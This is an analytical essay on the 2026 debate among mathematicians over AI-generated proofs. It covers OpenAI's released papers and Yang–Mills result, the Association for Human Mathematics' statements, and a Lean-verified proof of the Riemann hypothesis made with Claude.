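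He admits that when mathematicians now say their subject is about more than theorems, "it looks like an excuse". M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, made a sharper version of this criticism in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed with the Fields medallists that mathematics is about understanding. But universities count papers and journals compete for results, and he found it strange to build such a system over decades and then blame machines for doing well in it. This criticism doesn't refute Thurston, but it does mean that a boycott of OpenAI would leave much of the problem in place, since mathematicians would still hire and promote one another for theorems.

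A more serious difficulty for Bessis is that the models may produce concepts too. Before the October release, Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026) that the AI systems he had worked with were "already producing beautiful new ideas". Bessis has an explanation that falls between the two views. According to ikrima's commentary on the essay, *The Fall of the Theorem Economy*, Bessis argues that the literature contains many connections nobody has noticed, and that a model trained on all of it is well placed to find them. Bessis once discovered that the invention he was proudest of was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant field. If a model's proof contains a connection like that, a close reader could still learn a lot from it.

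### Other reasons to do mathematics

Thurston's view also has critics who care about understanding as much as he did. Tim Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agreed with much of the declaration and thought mathematics was in a crisis. His main objection was to its claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. About 25 years earlier he had described a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who want to understand and value problems because solving them helps with that. He placed himself among the problem-solvers and did not want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament was wrong.

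Gowers published this on 17 September, three weeks before the AHM statement, but it counts against AHM's assertion that mathematicians have "a particular vision of progress". If he is right, they have had several. His spectrum gives OpenAI less support than it might seem to, though, because a problem-solver wants to solve the problem and gets little satisfaction from reading that a machine has done it. Gowers had lost something himself, since his group in Cambridge had been studying how people find proofs in order to teach computers to do it, and language models then found proofs without the group's insights. He also disclosed that OpenAI had given him free and early access to some models but had never paid him.

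Gowers opened his post with a story from when he was about 11. He was trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to a third. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and took the differences between neighbours, 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences of those are 12, 18, 24, which go up by 6 each time. He found that fourth, fifth and higher powers also settle down to a constant if one keeps taking differences. For nth powers the constant is

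n! = 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n.

He didn't prove the theorem, but when a teacher later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better.

Gowers told the story to support the medallists' point that people learn from a problem even when they fail to solve it. The story also shows that they can learn from a problem that has already been solved. Gowers did not know that Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. A student could likewise learn from the October problems by trying them before reading the answers.

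### Proofs too large for one person

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, wrote the other response to the medallists that Proofs and Prompts published on 18 September. He accepted that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, have always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs, and he expected AI to be another step.

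His example was the classification of the finite simple groups. A finite group is a limited collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The simple groups are the building blocks of the others, roughly as primes are for whole numbers. The classification sorts all the finite simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof runs to thousands of pages, written by many authors over several decades. Nguyen pointed out that no individual can fully absorb it. Mathematicians use the theorem anyway, so they can't consistently reject an AI proof merely because it is too long for anyone to understand completely.

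This rules out requiring one person to understand a whole proof, but it still allows a weaker rule that each part should have somebody who understands it. The classification mostly met this standard, because every paper had authors who could answer questions about it. An AI proof may at first have nobody who can do that. Nguyen thought a "village of mathematicians" could interpret such a proof afterwards, and that having to do so might make them think harder about what is worth understanding.

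The classification also shows the risk of relying on people. Specialists announced that it was complete in the early 1980s, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. Lean would not have accepted a proof with that gap. A large human proof may therefore be easier to explain than a machine's but less reliable.

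Nguyen went on to call understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Sailors once needed great skill to work out their longitude, but satellite navigation now does it for them and nobody mourns the change. The comparison is convincing for someone who only needs the answer, but whether it holds for pure mathematics depends partly on what one thinks mathematics is. Nguyen leans towards Platonism, the view that mathematical facts exist whether or not anybody knows them, so for him a machine that finds more of them has plainly achieved something. *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue, 2026) contrasts this view with the idea that people invent mathematics. On the second view, it is less clear what a theory is before anyone has thought it through.

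### Keeping problems unsolved

By late October some mathematicians wanted to reserve certain problems for people, and others wanted to ban AI from research altogether. In his essay of 24 October for Proofs and Prompts, András Juhász argued that if these problems have value to the public, leaving them unsolved to preserve the human process of discovery harms the public. If they have none, he wrote, it is hard to explain why mathematicians should work on them. He imagined cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks using AI but preferred the understanding they gained from running experiments, a comparison similar to Brett Hall's.

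Juhász wrote that he was deliberately not singling out any author, and nothing in the essay shows that he meant AHM. His argument applies only partly to AHM, which did not demand a ban in its October statement but would clearly have preferred that OpenAI not use its model on the problems.

The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that a problem is valuable to the public because of what people learn while working on it. In skybrian's extracts, Bessis compares this to people going to the gym even though industrial robots are far stronger. Juhász would probably ask why the public should pay for mathematicians' exercise, since he said that research should advance public knowledge and not provide "opportunities for personal growth". The best answer is that the public benefits later, when people use what they learned to prove or apply something else. That is a claim about results, and it could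 be false if AI models become better at the later steps too.

He also compared opponents of AI to a coachman who sees the first cars and insists that the purpose of travel is to enjoy the journey. Unlike a passenger, who doesn't have to know the route, a mathematician often needs to know how the last proof worked in order to prove the next theorem. Juhász allowed for this by assuming that the AI produces a "checkable, human-readable proof" that people can study, a condition that many of the October papers met poorly.

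Juhász noted that mathematicians had begun to describe problems as mere proxies for theory now that AI could beat them at solving problems in some areas. It is reasonable to suspect that they took this view because of AI, given how the profession awards prizes, but Thurston described problems in much the same way in 1993, when AI did not threaten his job.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can explain

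An extreme test of these arguments came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof only in Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that it has 17 million lines. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, then said he had been joking and the true figure was 60,000. At ten minutes a page, reading that once would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Alpöge guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary.

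The proof is correct. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs, and the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared their "full confidence" in it the next day. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) claims that no mathematician can "confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct". By that standard, mathematicians could hardly be certain of any long proof, and human referees miss more errors than Lean does. AHM is more convincing when it says that nobody understands the proof.

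Someone who shares Nguyen's view can point to the hundreds of papers and books that mathematicians have written about what follows if the hypothesis is true. Those consequences, such as the tighter limit on errors in counting primes, are now proven, and people can use them without reading 17 million lines. AHM should count this as progress too, since even Thurston accepted that people sometimes just need results they can rely on.

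The gain is smaller than the problem's fame suggests, because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. They hoped to learn more from the proof than from the answer. Terence Tao had said in March that people prized such problems partly because solving them seemed to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams reports that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either. In April, according to ikrima's paraphrase, Bessis thought it rational to spend ten billion dollars of computing on the equations for containing plasma, even if people had to wait a century to understand the solution. Spending it on the Riemann hypothesis made less sense to him because people pursue that problem for its meaning.

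The Association for Human Mathematics counts the loss of the problem itself as a harm. It argues that the hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that the new proof "fails to advance mathematical understanding in the same way". Juhász had answered this general argument in October. He wrote that if reaching a goal does damage, one has to wonder how important the goal was, and that most solved problems lead to deeper ones. His answer works well for a proof that people can read, because the next questions usually come from seeing which step was hard or which assumption the proof didn't need. So far nobody can see either in Alpöge's proof.

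Mathematical expertise could also be lost, though this would take longer to notice. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told The Washington Post (2026) in August that there was a chance of a world where "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". If students stop training because machines prove the theorems, there may be no community left to interpret the proofs. One unreadable proof will not cause this, and a famous one might even attract people who want to be first to explain it.

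An explanation that specialists could follow would count as progress for both sides. Thurston wrote that within a field, one mathematician can often convey a significant proof to others in an hour's talk. If a number theorist could do this for the Riemann hypothesis, and then use the main idea to prove something else, Nguyen and Juhász would have a better mathematical toolkit and AHM would have the understanding it asked for. Specialists managed something similar with the quasi-Riemann theorem in about two weeks, but they had a 199-page paper to work from. The Clay Mathematics Institute expects that reaching a "rigorous human understanding" of the full proof will be arduous.

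People are more likely to explain mathematics if they get credit for it. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposed that universities reward a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have rewarded the proof of an open problem. He thought this would also help outsiders see what mathematicians contribute. The proposal would restore the incentive that Bessis destroyed with his last slide, since someone could build a career by explaining a theorem that another person or a machine had already claimed.

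The two sides would still disagree if an AI model wrote the explanation. Juhász would presumably welcome it as long as people could learn from it. The Association for Human Mathematics objects on its website to the "automated production and consumption of mathematics". Thurston would judge the explanation by whether it helped mathematicians think more clearly, whoever had written it.

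## From OpenAI's donation to the Riemann hypothesis, mid-October to December

On 15 October, nine days after it released its 722 papers, OpenAI pledged $5 million to help mathematicians understand AI-generated results. It then changed how it published its most important proofs, and in November a committee of outside experts found fault with one of them. On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AHM responded with a second statement, which people mocked as they had the first. By early December AHM had better evidence for its complaints about how AI companies publish mathematics, but much weaker grounds for doubting the results.

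### OpenAI's $5 million

OpenAI promised the money to the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science in New York. The Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians "navigate the rapid rise of artificial intelligence". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that researchers will submit proposals and the foundation will oversee the awards. The money can pay for workshops, conferences and other activities in which researchers assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the recipients AI tools and computing power.

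Part of the $15 million is not cash. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026) puts Anthropic's share at $5 million, made up of money, computing and access to its model Claude. That leaves $5 million for the foundation. Even if the whole sum were cash and went towards explaining the October release, it would come to

$15,000,000 ÷ 372 ≈ $40,000

for each of the 372 groups of papers, which is less than a year's pay for a postdoctoral researcher in the United States. Leech and colleagues had roughly estimated that finding a result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, so explaining one properly may cost far more than finding it.

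On 7 October, the day AHM described the papers as "purporting to contain solutions", OpenAI withdrew three of them. 凤凰网 explains that a quantity in one proof should have been −1 under the paper's own conventions, but the model had used +1. With the right sign, a count that had to be zero was not zero, so a theorem the proof relied on no longer applied. The other two papers used the same construction, and one of them was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. AHM could fairly cite the withdrawals as a reason for its doubt, though they made up only about 0.4% of the 722 papers. A complete formalization in Lean would have caught the mistake, because Lean rejects a step with the wrong sign.

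Correct proofs also needed readers. Justin Solomon, an associate dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, admitted on a podcast that he gave up on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof within the first few pages.

AGMAI had asked companies to pay for work on human understanding and to let independent nonprofits choose the projects, and the Simons arrangement largely does this. AHM can claim less of the credit, because on 6 October, the day before AHM published anything about the release, OpenAI had already promised to fund workshops. Euronews presented the pledge as an attempt to solve a "mathematician backlash problem" and included AHM's sentence about who had asked for the work in its summary. That sentence was eight days old by then, so it was not a response to the money.

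The grants make AHM's boycott harder to interpret. A mathematician who accepts one is working for the Simons Foundation, but may be using OpenAI's models and computing to explain OpenAI's papers. AHM could reasonably count that as work with OpenAI, but it would then be asking people to turn down money for what it says mathematics lacks. The foundation also supports Quanta Magazine, which has reported on many of these events and describes itself as editorially independent.

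### The quantum Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, and this time it did not simply put everything on GitHub. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* explains that the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them. The experts recommended a different strategy for each result. OpenAI also described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still had to turn into scientific understanding. This concedes part of AHM's argument, since AHM had complained less than three weeks earlier that releasing hundreds of such files was not scholarship.

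One of the results was in harmonic analysis and another in computer science. The third was in physics, and it caused the most trouble. In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a new type of theory, as 4gravitons (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists*, recounts. Physicists now use theories of this type to describe the forces between elementary particles. To predict a quantity O, they average it over every possible configuration A of a field:

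⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O(A) e^(−S(A)) dA.

Here S(A), the action, is larger when the field is stronger, so configurations with strong fields count for less, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. A field has a value at every point of space and time, so the integral runs over infinitely many variables, and it isn't obvious that such an integral means anything. Physicists can replace space and time with a grid, where the average makes sense, and then make the grid finer and finer. But they had no proof that the answers converge to a well-defined theory in four dimensions.

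Proving that such a theory exists is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November.

David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in California, chaired the group that examined the proof. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The group decided to keep the proof private while checking it. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, OpenAI's result extended well beyond pure Yang–Mills theory to quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and to completions of the Standard Model of particle physics.

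On 27 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted a passage from AGMAI's request for immediate release. AGMAI expressed great respect for the scientists leading the work, but wrote that "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean formalization, which by its own account was now complete, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay. AGMAI does not name the result in the passage, but it almost certainly means Yang–Mills, because the passage appeared the morning after OpenAI's announcement and Gross's committee later acknowledged "a good deal of controversy" over its decision to withhold that proof.

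The disagreement was not between OpenAI's supporters and its opponents. Edward Witten, a member of AGMAI, wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the Yang–Mills problem with Jaffe, who was on the committee that was holding back the proof.

On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean file matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Two days later, Lausson reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) that mathematicians were pressing them to publish. The committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week, but the 1,147-page written proof would come later. The Lean proof came out on 10 November (Lausson, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens,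 la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, 2026), two weeks after AGMAI's request.

On 25 November the committee explained the delay and released everything else it had, marked as unassessed. It had accepted the Yang–Mills result, but Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem would be too weak, for example, if it stated only that some quantum field theory satisfies the usual axioms, because a theory of particles that never interact also satisfies them. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

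The proof's success in the stronger tests helps AHM's critics, because anyone who dismisses OpenAI's mathematics as publicity has to explain why the proof passed them. Experts looked for a difference between what the company announced and what it had proved, and they found one, but they still concluded that the result was right.

The missing credit supports the case made by AHM and the Fields medallists. Steven Miller and others had made the same complaint in August, and on 6 October OpenAI had committed to better citations in future releases. Its next major release had the same fault. The model may have written the manuscript before the company made that promise, but OpenAI still announced the result without fixing the citations.

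The weak theorem gives some support to both AHM and its critics. It shows that a company can have a valid Lean proof and still overstate what it proved, which supports AHM's call for scepticism. But people found the problem by examining OpenAI's work closely. The committee wrote that it had "neither expected nor solicited" the company's claim, which is close to AHM's complaint that mathematicians had not asked for the October results, but it concluded that it had a responsibility to check the claim.

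Checking a proof does not require a private arrangement with OpenAI. If the company had published the proof on 26 October, as AGMAI wanted, everyone could have examined it, including the same five people. The committee still valued a short, fixed delay because it lets experts explain what a result does and doesn't establish. But it accepted that it should not set such a policy itself, and promised to hold nothing back before physicists had discussed the matter openly.

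### The Riemann hypothesis

In the summer, an Anthropic employee had given the Riemann hypothesis to an unreleased version of Claude, according to the company's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Claude did not solve the problem, but it improved the lower bound on the share of zeros in the critical strip that lie on its middle line, where all of them lie if the hypothesis is true. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work, while people at the company encouraged it to "keep going". James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis.

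Even a share of 100% would not have been enough. The number of zeros up to height T in the strip is roughly

N(T) ≈ (T/2π) log(T/2πe).

Suppose √T of the zeros up to height T were off the line. At a height of a trillion, that would be a million exceptions among about 4 trillion zeros, or one in 4 million. The share of exceptions would shrink towards zero as T grew, so in the limit 100% of the zeros would lie on the line, but the hypothesis would still be false.

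Levent Alpöge announced the full proof with Claude just over three months later. Maynard may still be right about the approaches from August, since Alpöge's proof might not depend on them.

Many mathematicians had said they would welcome this. Howlett (2026), in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*, recalls a group at a Harvard workshop in October 2024 who all agreed that they just wanted to read the proof of their favourite problem, whether a person or a computer solved it. In November a computer solved the most famous problem of all, but the proof was 17 million lines of Lean with no paper to explain it.

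Its length alone does not make it unreadable. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September had 13 million lines, but specialists had understood that theorem's proof for decades because people had explained it in papers and books. Landymore reports that another mathematician, who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for over a decade, released his own claimed proof early because of Alpöge's announcement. It is less than 1,000 pages long and, if correct, may be the readable proof people wanted.

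People remained interested in the subject after the Riemann hypothesis was proved. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge, the audience packed the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### AHM's second statement

AHM responded on the day of the announcement with a statement of about 350 words, much longer than its October statement. It now objected to a value system that puts "technical validity of logical statements over accountability, clarity, accessibility, and understanding". It described programs that investigate deep mathematical questions as "instruments of power", warned that AI companies were concentrating this power, and called for democratic oversight of them. AHM no longer mentioned lawsuits or who had asked for the work, and it didn't repeat its call to stop working with OpenAI.

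Calling for democratic oversight is a better answer to the guild charge. In October AHM had appealed mainly to what mathematicians wanted, which made it easy for critics to accuse it of protecting its own territory. Democratic oversight would give power to the public and its representatives, including people who have never read a proof.

The new argument also has gaps. AHM wrote that scientific power leads to other kinds of power that "can directly threaten human lives", but didn't explain how a proof about prime numbers would do so. It could have pointed to encryption, which relies on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. A company whose models are unusually good at hard problems might find a way to read other people's messages before anyone else knew it was possible. AHM also didn't specify who the overseers should be or what they should be able to forbid. A regulator could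 require companies to test dangerous models without taking a position on whether AI should prove theorems.

AHM had a strong case on accountability. Under the standards AGMAI had described in September, authors should understand their argument and take full responsibility for it. Alpöge claimed the proof by putting his name to it, but Landymore quotes him as writing that "I can't produce anything readable anyway". A mathematician with a question about the argument had nobody who could answer it, though this doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

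The statement ended by urging mathematicians to build a future in which research is "free from dependence on AI models and their corporate owners". In October, AHM had only asked people to stop working with one company. The new appeal comes closer to asking them to give up AI, although a mathematician could perhaps satisfy it by using AI models without depending on them.

### How certain a Lean check is

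AHM's weakest claim was that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the proof was correct. This was hard to defend after 21 November, when the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed the proof, but AHM was writing a day earlier. The previous sentence began "At this time", which AHM may have meant to apply to this claim too.

Even after a proof passes a Lean check, a mathematician could be wrong about it in two main ways. The checking program could have a bug, though running the proof through several programs makes this very unlikely to matter. The formal statement could also differ from the intended one, but people can check that easily in this case because the Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state.

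A number theorist can compare that line with the formal version, and look up how Lean's library defines ζ, without reading any of the 17 million lines that follow. The Yang–Mills theorem was harder to check because it takes many definitions to say what a quantum field theory is, and the committee did find a weakness there. In another example, from Quanta Magazine, researchers at Meta claimed in May to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors. These cases are a reason to check what a Lean file proves, particularly when it contains many new definitions. Someone who has checked the statement can be more confident than a referee who has read a long proof by hand.

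In November, the AI start-up Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups and reported 96 errors in 47 of the published papers, all minor and correctable. Mathematicians had relied on the theorem for decades without noticing these errors, and they were right to rely on it. If AHM applied its standard of full certainty consistently, it would have to doubt the classification more than it doubts the Riemann hypothesis.

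Formalization can also help mathematicians whose proofs other people have struggled to check. In 2013 Harald Helfgott, of France's National Center for Scientific Research, claimed to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes (21, for example, is the sum of 3, 5 and 13). His initial proof had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. In November 2026 it passed a formal check by computer. AHM's account of a conflict between technical validity and human understanding leaves out cases like this one, in which a computer verified a mathematician's own proof that people can read.

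### The November ridicule

People on social media mocked the second statement too. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist who works on AI, was among those who posted about it. As in October, a few prominent posts can't show how most readers reacted.

The statement invited ridicule because people who had just heard that a computer had checked every step of the proof could read AHM's remark about certainty as a refusal to accept an answer. The remark also drew attention away from AHM's better point, that a proof can be certain while nobody understands it. AHM could have accepted that the theorem was true without weakening its argument about accountability or power.

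By then, the critics' own position also had difficulties. Scott Aaronson had argued in October that it would be impossible to stop people from using AI on open problems. In November, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture in quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made in 2009. This supports his argument, since a boycott of OpenAI would not have prevented it. But Quanta Magazine reports that Aaronson had mixed feelings about the news, though someone can be sorry that an AI company solved a problem and still think it was entitled to do so.

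### The boycott and public opinion

There is little sign that mathematicians stopped working with OpenAI because AHM asked them to. This is only weak evidence that few did, because people who turn down a consulting job or cancel a subscription don't usually announce it, and those who had never intended to work for OpenAI had nothing to stop doing. But AHM didn't report any departures in its November statement, when it had an obvious reason to mention them.

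The public evidence suggests the opposite. Within three weeks of AHM's appeal, OpenAI had found outside experts to organise groups around all three of its new results. Most of Gross's committee are physicists, and AHM had not addressed its appeal to them, so their cooperation is weaker evidence about mathematicians. AGMAI's members are mathematicians and mathematical physicists, and they were still pressing OpenAI about its releases in late October, so they plainly thought they could criticise the company while advising it.

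The Riemann proof also showed the limits of the October appeal. Alpöge worked for Anthropic and used its model, so he could have produced the proof even if every mathematician had left OpenAI. A wider boycott might make it harder for companies to find experts to explain and promote their results, but it could not stop them from getting those results.

AHM's worries about powerful AI companies may have a larger audience outside mathematics. Opinion polls generally find more Americans worried than excited about AI.

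Many people who worry about AI might support the democratic oversight AHM called for in November. It is much less clear whether they agree with AHM about proofs, since a person can fear AI and still be delighted that it solved the Riemann hypothesis. General polls about AI don't cover AHM's statement, so they can't show whether people sided with the association or with those who mocked it.
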